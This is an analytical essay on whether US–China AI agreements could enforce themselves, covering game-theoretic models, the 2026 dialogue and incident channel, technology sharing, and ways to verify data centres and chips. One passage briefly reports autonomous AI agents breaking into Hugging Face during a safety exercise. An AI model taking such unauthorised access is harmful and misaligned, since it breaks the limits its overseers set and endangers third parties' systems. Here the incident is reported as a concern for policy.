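# How international AI agreements can enforce themselves: joint projects, shared infrastructure and the location of data centres

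## What makes an international agreement self-enforcing, and which AI agreements exist?

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises between governments about how they will build, share, limit or report on AI systems. As with all promises between states, a government can give notice under a withdrawal clause or simply stop complying, and no higher authority can force it to return. International courts hear disputes only between states that have accepted their jurisdiction, and they have no police to enforce their rulings. The problem is greatest for the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, because no third country is strong enough to make either comply. Any agreement between them will last only while each is better off in it than out of it.

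Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when each member keeps it, without an outside enforcer, because it gains more by doing so than by breaking or leaving the agreement. Telser (1980) developed the idea for commerce in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, where a buyer and a seller may keep trading even though no court enforces their agreement. In his theory, each party decides alone whether to continue. It stops if, and only if, its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing, which is the sum of future benefits, with distant and uncertain ones counting for less.

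*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes agreements in which no neutral party decides whether a violation has happened, whether it was deliberate, or how much damage it did. The parties judge this for themselves, and the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers the violation. In Telser's account, the agreement stays in force while each party believes it is better off with it. A government that overestimates how well it would do alone may therefore leave an agreement that would have served it.

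### Staying in and complying

A country decides whether to join an agreement and stay in it, and whether to obey its rules while a member. The agreement can fail on either decision. A country will not join or stay if its outside option, meaning what it could get on its own, is worth more than membership. Leaving is called exit. Breaking the rules while still a member, openly or in secret, is called defection. Theorists treat the two decisions separately. For instance, Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, requires a sequence of agreements to satisfy a participation constraint and a separate no-deviation constraint.

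Both tests depend on how much more a country gets from membership than from its outside option. Let M be the value of membership and O the value of the outside option. The country stays if M is at least as large as O. Let g be the extra gain from cheating before anyone notices, which grows with the detection lag (the time between a defection and its discovery). Let p be the chance that the partners find out and end the agreement. If they do, the country loses M − O, so it complies if g is no larger than p × (M − O).

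The outside option therefore matters for both tests. If M were 100, O were 80 and g were 30, for example, the country would have good reason to join, but once inside it would cheat, because it would gain 30 and lose only 20 even if it were certain to be caught. Better inspection could not fix this agreement. The members would have to make membership more valuable, make the outside option worse, reduce the gain from cheating or add to the penalty, for example with an asset worth at least 10 that the country is sure to forfeit if it cheats.

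The timing of rewards also matters. Ray studied agreements between a principal, who can commit to the current agreement but must find it worth taking part at each date, and an agent, who can renege on the current agreement. He proved that every efficient sequence of such agreements reaches, after a finite number of dates, the continuation that is best for the agent. This suggests that the prospect of good terms later keeps the agent honest early on, so the party that can cheat should get its rewards late. The result applies only loosely to two great powers, because both can renege, but it is still a reason to avoid giving rewards in advance.

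Reviewing a book on self-enforcing agreements, Rasmusen argues that a written agreement is useful even if no court will enforce it. It makes each party's expectations clear, which helps the parties coordinate and avoid disputes. Clear terms also help with compliance, because a member can punish only violations it can recognise.

### What there is to share, withhold or seize

The AI systems at issue are trained models. In training, a computer processes huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called model weights, until the model's output improves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Because the weights are stored as a file, a government can share them by copying them, a spy can steal them the same way, and nobody can reliably take a copy back.

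Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and it comes from specialised chips. A government can withhold chips by refusing export licences, or cut off foreign customers who rent compute over the internet. A data centre is a building that houses these chips, often many thousands of them, with their power supply and cooling. It is fixed in place, so the host state (the country where it stands) can seize it or switch off its electricity. A frontier training run, which trains a model at or beyond the most capable level yet reached, uses a great deal of compute for weeks or months, so an agreement might limit or pool such runs.

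Five things could make an AI agreement worth keeping. Partners can respond in kind to cooperation and defection (reciprocity), which deters defection only if they expect to keep dealing with each other. They can share technology, so that a country that leaves stops receiving new models or methods. They can own a project jointly, so that a member that quits gives up its share. They can grant revocable access to infrastructure, mainly chips and data centres. Finally, they can place assets within one another's reach as hostages, which a country loses if it breaks the agreement.

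### The dialogue and the incident channel

The agreements the United States and China had reached by December 2026 make almost no use of these devices. Their first official dialogue on AI was in Geneva in May 2024. The American side called the talks "candid and constructive", the Chinese side described them in similarly polite terms, and both wanted to continue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel then lapsed with the change of US administration. Neither government appears to have committed anything that it would lose if the channel lapsed.

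US–China talks on AI revived under President Trump. China announced a new AI dialogue after his visit to Beijing in May 2026, and on 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not include chip export controls. President Xi visited the White House four days later. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records his view that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that humans must keep AI under control.

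Both governments published the results as the visit ended. Item seven of the Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), also covers the dialogue and the channel, but calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Neither text is a treaty, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

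A government that left the dialogue would lose a regular chance to hear how the other judges the dangers. It might also lose a chance to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange such methods (reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). No chips, tariff cuts or money appear to depend on attendance.

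A snub over AI could do indirect harm by souring the talks on what follows the two countries' tariff truce, which runs to 10 January 2027. Events in November suggest otherwise. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 16 November and the two presidents still met three days later, although analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Beijing was prepared to answer further restrictions in kind. The AI talks and the economic dispute seem to be separate. That protects the AI talks from the dispute, but it also means that neither country stays in them for the sake of trade.

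The incident channel promises more, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to Reuters, cited in VOA (2026). Senior officials were relying on direct contact with one another instead.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first need a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. This has already happened within one country, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings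 Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that gravely harm people or the economy, such as a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system launched by accident.

Such a channel would help each side tell an accident from an attack, which is roughly how Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides the possible incidents. In Telser's setting no third party makes that judgment, so a government that cannot make it may retaliate against an accident. A government that abandoned the channel would lose the other's warnings and its best chance of convincing the other that an accident was not an attack. That loss could be large in a crisis but is close to nothing in a quiet year.

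Getting governments to comply looks harder than getting them to join. A government that conceals an embarrassing incident mainly risks that the other side will stop reporting too. It can also deny having broken any rule as long as the two sides have no public definition of "incident". Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, which suggests that full reporting would put some of that information at risk.

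Some advocates would settle for a channel without enforceable commitments. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary one that officials would keep in use through routine exchanges. Clearly adversarial incidents would go to other channels. This design passes the compliance test because it has no rules to break. Some evidence suggests that modest arrangements last. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren point to the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude that dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that Brookings' own unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University has survived because of mutual interest, without mutual trust.

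China-US Focus is more doubtful about the value of an AI hotline, given the trouble with earlier crisis lines between the two countries. Both judgments may be right. The incident channel is largely an emergency line, and such a line can fail in an emergency even when regular meetings have gone on for years.

Beliefs about the outside option probably explain why the two governments agreed to so little. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump said after the September visit that the United States led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and that the September results may be close to the most the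 relationship allows. A leader that expects to stay ahead and a laggard that expects to catch up will both estimate O to be high. A demanding agreement would therefore probably fail the participation test, though one that requires very little of them can still pass.

### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. CNA noted that the White House had yet to release its own account of the meeting. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination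 against AI safety risks and for lasting human control. It does not use the word "guardrails", and its "action plan" is for the relationship as a whole.

Either side could drop the guardrails now without losing anything it had received, since neither has publicly handed anything over. Most of the embarrassment would fall on Trump, who announced the guardrails two months after saying he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the US lead. He may also have had much of the benefit already. James Chen of Tamkang University told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win" after the midterm elections, in which the Democrats took both chambers of Congress. By Ray's reasoning, a reward does little to secure performance if it comes first. The presidents are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put something in writing.

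Bessent described a more definite promise. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first rule covers every military decision that uses AI, while the second covers only "major" operations, a term open to interpretation. Neither government had explained how the pledge would work by 28 November, when *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reviewed it.

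A government that broke this pledge by letting software launch a major operation by itself could expect its rival to do the same. That penalty deters a breach only if the rival can detect it, and neither government has described a way to check whether a person approved a given strike. China-US Focus raises the same objection to parallel statements in general, arguing that governments have trouble verifying and enforcing them. The pledge may still hold, because a government that fears losing control of its own forces will keep people in command whatever its rival does. In that case g, the gain from cheating, is zero or less. If autonomous operations came to offer a large military advantage, g would rise, and nothing announced in Shenzhen would raise the penalty to match.

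## When is the threat of retaliation enough to keep countries in?

Like the pledge on military AI, a more demanding agreement, such as a pause in frontier training runs, would rely on the threat of retaliation in kind. If one side secretly resumed training, the other would resume too. In the standard game-theory model, such threats work even when detection is slow, as long as both sides expect to deal with each other for many years, but AI makes that harder to expect.

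### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two countries have agreed to a pause, and in each period each either complies or trains in secret. If both comply, each gets a payoff R. If both train in secret, each gets P. If only one trains in secret, it gets T and the other gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

If the countries play only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other complies, 1 rather than 0 if it races). Both therefore race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by complying. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, faces the same problem in treaties on fisheries and plant protection. It calls self-enforcement a severe constraint, because no agreement can enforce itself in the simple prisoner's dilemma.

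Repetition gives each country something to lose. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a country puts on the next period compared with the present one, so that a payoff two periods away counts for δ^2. Suppose a country cheats, its partner finds out after k periods, and the partner then races for good. Theorists call this punishment a grim trigger. The cheater gains T − R in each of the k hidden periods and loses R − P in every period after that. With the weights applied, the total gain is (T − R)(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) and the total loss is (R − P)δ^k/(1 − δ). Compliance pays when the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to:

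δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

This condition is the earlier compliance test, g no larger than p × (M − O), with timing included and discovery assumed to be certain. The right-hand side of the new condition measures the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side shrinks with every period that the cheating stays hidden.

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 for a detection lag of six periods and 0.48 for a lag of seven, so the agreement survives a lag of up to six. Permanent compliance is worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for cheating that the partner discovers after six periods and 30.9 for cheating it discovers after seven. If a period is a year, the partner has six years to notice, and the threat of retaliation would be enough to sustain almost any agreement that allows some inspection.

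### Do both sides prefer a pause to a race?

The formula assumes that R is larger than P, which a government may doubt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game with payoffs of 2.4 for T, 2 for P, 1 for R and 0.6 for S. In any single round, two players who both cut corners on safety do better than two who both take care. Game theorists call this a Deadlock game. The players gain nothing from an agreement to hold back, so the threat of losing it does not deter them.

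The risk of losing everything turns this Deadlock into a dilemma. Over the whole race, two careful players can each expect 59 points, while two careless players can each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of keeping their winnings. Mutual carelessness is therefore worse for both than mutual care once each player's accumulated risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%. Two governments that accept this model could still disagree about an agreement if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 30%.

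*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a richer model. Two AI developers choose how fast to advance, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced developer gets ahead of the safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that ends all future profits. The paper proves that, for risks below a certain ceiling, the threat of a permanent race can keep both developers at the safe pace if and only if each prefers staying at that pace forever to racing forever. The model is about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

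The threat of a race deters a party only if it prefers the agreement to a race. An American government that shares Trump's confidence in the US lead, and expects to survive a race, will value a race (P) about as much as mutual cooperation (R), or more. A Chinese threat to race would then do little to deter it.

### What a decisive lead does to the threat

The calculation so far assumed that the game goes on indefinitely. Suppose instead that each period carries a 20% chance of a breakthrough that ends the game, with payoffs of zero for both sides afterwards. The next period then has only an 80% chance of happening, so its weight falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Since 0.72^2 is 0.52 and 0.72^3 is 0.37, the agreement survives a detection lag of two periods instead of six. The chance of an early end reduces the expected punishment more than the expected gain from cheating, because the punishment comes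 later.

Assuming payoffs of zero favours the agreement, because it leaves the cheater without a prize. Suppose instead that a breakthrough made before the cheating is discovered gives the cheater a decisive lead worth W, while in an open race each side is as likely to lose W as to win it. The agreement then fails if W is more than about 17.5, even when the partner discovers the cheating after a single period. That threshold is less than twice the value of permanent compliance, which is 10.7 in this version of the game.

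A breakthrough at a known date would be worse still. Neither side has a reason to comply in the last round, because there is no later round in which to punish cheating. Both sides know this, so the threat of punishment also fails in the round before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. Uncertainty about the date prevents this complete collapse, which is why the agreement above still tolerates a lag of two periods. But if forecasts of a decisive breakthrough converged on a particular year, compliance could weaken well before then.

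The winner of such a race need not fear later punishment, which also makes its earlier promises less credible. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) analyses a weak state that expects to become strong. To keep the peace, it must promise its stronger adversary at least as much as the adversary could secure by acting now. Once the balance has shifted, the newly strong state may prefer to break that promise, and it will if the shift is large and rapid enough. The adversary foresees this and acts while it still can. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, adds that both states would prefer a guarantee to a fight, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state dominates.

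In AI, the rising state could be a leader about to pull away or a laggard about to overtake. A leader close to building a system that would put it permanently ahead can promise to share the benefits, but the laggard could not enforce that promise later. The laggard therefore has a reason to break the agreement first, even if it would have kept the same agreement with an equal.

Fudenberg and Koh show that a lead also weakens punishment after cheating is discovered. In the simple game, discovery puts the two sides level again at P. In their model, a developer that cheats builds up a lead before its rival notices. The rival then races too but never catches up, so the cheater keeps earning more until disaster strikes. When the risk of disaster is moderate, pacing lasts only if the lag before the rival detects cheating stays below a maximum, L*. When the risk is lower, no lag is short enough.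 They suggest shortening the lag with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and track its unreleased models.

### The time left to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long a country has to react to cheating. It models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind, with payoffs ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the follower secretly resumes research on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, twice its original lag. It takes longer because 81% of the follower's progress had come from picking up the leader's methods, and it has fewer of them left to learn as the gap closes.

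The 12 months shrink during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A follower that waits a year before cheating catches up in 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs only 5.7. The leader's visible advantage stays the same throughout, but the follower's capacity to close the gap grows. Gan contrasts this with Powell's setting, where power itself shifts.

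The threat of retaliation can keep countries in an agreement even if inspectors miss some secret advances. In Gan's example, compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1, so a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to deter a secret advance. But as the time to respond gets shorter, the two countries have to pay for more monitoring to maintain that chance. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs them more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. With a two-month delay between discovering a breach and restarting research, the agreement could last only until month 10.9.

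An agreement between equal rivals is harder to sustain. In Gan's model, it lasts 12.4 months if a 12-month head start is decisive, and never begins if a six-month head start is decisive. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these durations are not forecasts. The finding that response time shrinks rests on fewer assumptions. It holds whenever research capacity grows during a pause that freezes everything else.

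One remedy is to make the pause shorter and renew it often. If a cheater would need eight months of secret work to overtake a paused leader, a six-month pause ends too soon for it to succeed. Short pauses limit what a cheater can gain, but each expiry also gives both sides a convenient moment to leave.

### Would the injured party retaliate?

A threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the potential cheater believes it. In Gan's main example, a leader that discovers the follower has secretly advanced does better by restarting than by waiting. When he raises the race's chance of catastrophe to 80%, the leader would rather stay paused and fall behind than join in, so the follower can cheat without fear of retaliation. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat more credible by making a race more survivable, but in this case the agreement can hold only between month 6.1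 and month 10.4.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk has the opposite effect. If the danger is great enough, developers keep to the safe pace without any threat, however long it takes to detect cheating. The results differ because Gan assumes that a cheater is always better off advancing alone than complying, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model a high enough risk makes racing a bad choice for the racer. Fear of catastrophe can therefore hold an agreement together if both sides share it, but if only one side is afraid, its threat to retaliate is weaker.

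Another problem with permanent punishment is that it hurts both countries. Once each is getting 1 instead of 3, both have a reason to forgive and start again, and a cheater that expects forgiveness has less to fear. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) therefore includes a "renegotiation-proof" model, which excludes punishments the members would later agree to call off.

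Quick detection makes the threat of retaliation easier to believe, because a short punishment is then enough. In the simple game with δ at 0.9, if a country discovers its partner's cheating after one period, two periods of racing are enough to leave the cheater worse off. If the cheating stays hidden for six periods, the race has to last at least 21. A government might believe that its rival would race for two periods out of anger or prudence, but 21 periods is much harder to believe.

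### From two countries to many

Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, argues that whatever produces cooperation between states must be consistent with sovereignty and self-help. He distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange things of equal value and each withholds its part if the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. In diffuse reciprocity, states behave well towards a group out of a general sense of obligation and expect others to do the same over time, without balancing each exchange.

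The United States and China have little diffuse reciprocity, so any serious commitment on AI would probably have to rely on specific reciprocity, such as an inspection of one side's data centres in return for an inspection of the other's. These exchanges are hard to start because each side wants the other to go first. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote shortly before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules work on its own companies. Specific reciprocity also works badly when there are accidents, which is one reason to want a working incident channel first.

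The number of countries also matters. Barrett found in 1994 that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing agreements can do little to improve on what would happen without cooperation. His later paper, *A Theory of International Co-operation*, shows that the number of countries that can sustain cooperation depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three to as many as 200. Cooperation among 200 or so countries can enforce itself only when there is little to gain from it. When the gains are large, each country benefits greatly from the others' restraint and is tempted to stay outside, and the others cannot punish it without giving up gains of their own.

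An agreement between two AI powers avoids this difficulty at first, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect it to return. Their paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. They estimate that if only those two stopped, the next closest country would catch up, probably in a couple of years. They would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanction those that still refuse. The agreement would then rely on two strong members coercing the rest, and only the bargain between those two would have to enforce itself.

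States' good record of complying with existing treaties is weaker evidence about such an agreement than it seems. Some scholars had observed that states comply with most of their regulatory treaties even though enforcement is weak, and concluded that enforcement matters little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that the observation is largely correct but the conclusion does not follow, because states often comply only because they wrote treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

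By that measure the US–China dialogue is very shallow. Both governments could attend every meeting for ten years without showing that either would keep to a pause in training, because compliance shows this only when a government would gain by cheating.

### Can anyone check a promise about AI?

All of this assumes that countries eventually discover breaches. David Sacks, one of Trump's top advisers on AI, rejected this assumption in September 2026. Contrasting AI with the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union, he told Fox News, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." If he is right without exception, retaliation cannot work, because the detection lag k would have no limit, δ^k would fall to zero, and no agreement that leaves any gain from cheating would satisfy the formula.

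Whether the threat of retaliation is enough to keep countries in depends on what they promise. Large data centres are the easiest thing to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, if the host state let them in, inspectors could visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras without any new technology. Chips could also report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach known servers, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the result.

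Finding undeclared sites is harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but only 15% of the total to particular facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports these figures and cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which excludes any not labelled as data centres. The main sign of an unlabelled data centre is its cooling equipment. As facilities get smaller, they look more like other buildings, until searching for them becomes hopeless.

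Governments might also hide chips in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal clusters on the seabed, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated the question. It is unclear whether a state could build such clusters large enough for frontier training. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, since few companies make advanced chips and inspectors could monitor the chips from the factory onwards. This works better for new chips than for the millions already sold.

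Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are doing. An operator could keep a log of its computations and let inspectors re-run a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but cannot join a large training run. Most of these methods need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart think one version of a tamper-proof processor, which would sit beside a chip and monitor it, could be ready for existing chips in less than two years.

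The speed of a violation matters as much as its visibility. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If each H100 sustains about 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would take around two years to reach the limit. A hidden cluster of 5,000 would reach it in two or three days, and could complete a run a hundred times the limit in seven to eight months.

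Inspections every six months could therefore interrupt the larger run, but the smaller one would be long finished. Whether that matters depends on how much of an advantage the smaller run brings, because retaliation can come after the first technical breach as long as it comes before the advantage is decisive. Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, makes even the larger run harder to detect.

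Research into better algorithms is the hardest thing to observe. A new training method can raise a model's capabilities without more chips, and a researcher can carry the idea in her head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, some of them aimed at covert projects. The draft treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect this research. They can expose a programme that employs hundreds of people, but how soon is unknown, and a small team might go undetected.

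Sacks is therefore right about secret research and small clusters. He is also right about the present, since no government has agreed to the inspections needed for checking. But he overstates his case when it comes to large training runs in known data centres. Scher and Thiergart judge that many AI agreements could probably be verified even if countries needed them very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from those being inspected. Gan's 32% figure also suggests that imperfect checks can deter, at least until a lead becomes decisive.

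Gan leaves out the risk that inspection poses to the inspected country. He cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how the host trains its models, or where an attack would do most damage. A government could therefore refuse inspections even if it fully intended to comply.

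Rivals can reduce this burden by working on verification methods together before they sign anything. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compare several fields of safety research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and find verification among the best suited to joint work. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits, which helped advance arms control. The Soviet promises that Sacks cites as checkable could be checked partly because the two governments had developed the methods together.

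## Can shared technology persuade a lagging country not to race?

Inspections can expose cheating, but they give a lagging country no reason to accept staying behind. The leader can provide one by sharing some of its older discoveries for as long as the laggard stops its own research. In theory, this bargain can enforce itself, but only if the laggard is close enough to worry the leader and far enough behind to doubt that it would win.

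### The rules of the model

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) studies this bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager marked their draft as preliminary, and no later version seems to have appeared. According to the paper's page at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, the main result is that when technological supremacy brings high rewards, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

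In the model, two states accumulate units of AI knowledge, and one starts ahead by a gap of G units. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability ϕ. Both states see the results.
3. Both learn whether anyone has reached transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how much knowledge it takes. Each discovery that goes beyond what either state knew before has a probability θ of being the decisive one.
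4. The state with more knowledge decides how much of its lead, if any, to give away.

Each unit of knowledge yields α in every later period. If only one state has the unit, it gets all of α, and if both have it, each gets α/2. After the race, the winner gets τ in every period and the other state loses κ. Both states lose λ if either causes an accident, which here includes misuse and damage to international stability. Knowledge received from the leader carries no accident risk, because the leader has already tried it out.

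Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays at G. If the leader fails to hand over a unit, or the laggard does any research, both race from then on. This is the grim trigger strategy from ordinary repeated games. The leader is sure to win, the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

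The lagging country makes a large concession in this bargain by giving up any chance of reaching transformative AI first, while the leader keeps the decisive discovery to itself. The bargain also includes no terms on how the leader will behave once it has won.

### Why a gap of two works and a gap of three does not

In an example from Stafford and Trager, both states keep the bargain when the leader is two units of knowledge ahead. The laggard breaks it when the gap is one unit, and the leader breaks it when the gap is three or more. The example assumes that a period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery (ν = 0.4) and that each new discovery has a 10% chance of being the decisive one (θ = 0.1). A unit of knowledge yields 0.9 per period (α), while accidents from one state's research lower each side's expected payoff by 0.25 per period (λϕ). Winning adds 1 per period (τ), losing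 subtracts 4 (κ), and the weight on the next period (δ) is 0.95.

The model's rules explain the pattern. A leader that withholds a unit it owes avoids splitting the income from it, which saves 0.45 in every later period, or 8.6 in present value. But withholding also starts a race. The table compares the 8.6 with the cost of that race, and what the laggard can expect from the bargain with what it can expect from racing. The table's figures are present values and exclude income from knowledge the two states had at the start.

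| Gap | Laggard: bargain | Laggard: race | Leader: gain from withholding | Leader: loss from the race | Who breaks the bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 11.7 | The laggard |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 8.6 | 9.3 | Neither |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 8.6 | 8.1 | The leader |

The bargain has a negative payoff for the laggard because it ends with the other side winning. At a gap of two, the laggard accepts it only because a race would be worse. The leader also has only a small incentive to keep sharing. It would lose 9.3 by cheating and gain 8.6, so it would stop sharing if it were slightly more confident of winning.

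The laggard in this example never gives up on its own, so the leader cannot just wait for it to drop out. Even when the laggard is hopelessly far behind, it loses 1.25 from a period of research, including the expected harm from its own accidents, but gains knowledge worth 3.4 on average.

If knowledge were less valuable, a large gap would be enough to prevent a race. With the other numbers unchanged, a distant laggard stops research without being given any technology once α falls below about 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.5, a distant laggard would continue, but the leader is willing to share however far ahead it is, because it wants to avoid the laggard's accidents. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. Above 0.5, fear of accidents is no longer enough to make the leader share, so it shares only with a laggard that might overtake it. Sharing then prevents a race only in a middle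 range of gaps, which they call the Goldilocks effect. If α is too high, both sides are so eager for knowledge that sharing can't prevent a race at any gap.

Surprisingly, higher stakes make the bargain easier to keep. When Stafford and Trager lower the stakes (κ) from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the bargain at any gap, but the leader breaks it at every gap, even a gap of one. The leader has less to fear from losing, so it has less reason to share technology to keep its rival from racing.

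The bargain also depends on the breakthrough being far away. In the worked case, the leader can expect to reach transformative AI after 25 periods, which gives the laggard many years of free knowledge. If θ rises to 0.3, the wait falls to about eight periods. The laggard would then accept the bargain only at a gap of five or more, while the leader would keep it only at a gap of three or less, so no gap suits both. Technology sharing, like the threat of retaliation, therefore works best when nobody expects a decisive breakthrough soon.

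### Who thinks the gap is how large?

The model's units of knowledge cannot be converted into months, so nobody can say whether the gap between the United States and China is one, two or three units. The two governments' beliefs about the gap are more informative. President Trump has claimed a lead of at least a year, and a leader that feels safe behaves like the leader at a gap of three. If China's government believes it is about to catch up, it behaves like the laggard at a gap of one. Both would then refuse a bargain that would suit them if they both believed the gap was two.

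*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for speed as they build a dangerous military technology. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. Openness about capabilities lowers the overall risk in the model unless a small lead is enough to decide the race, which may well be true of AI.

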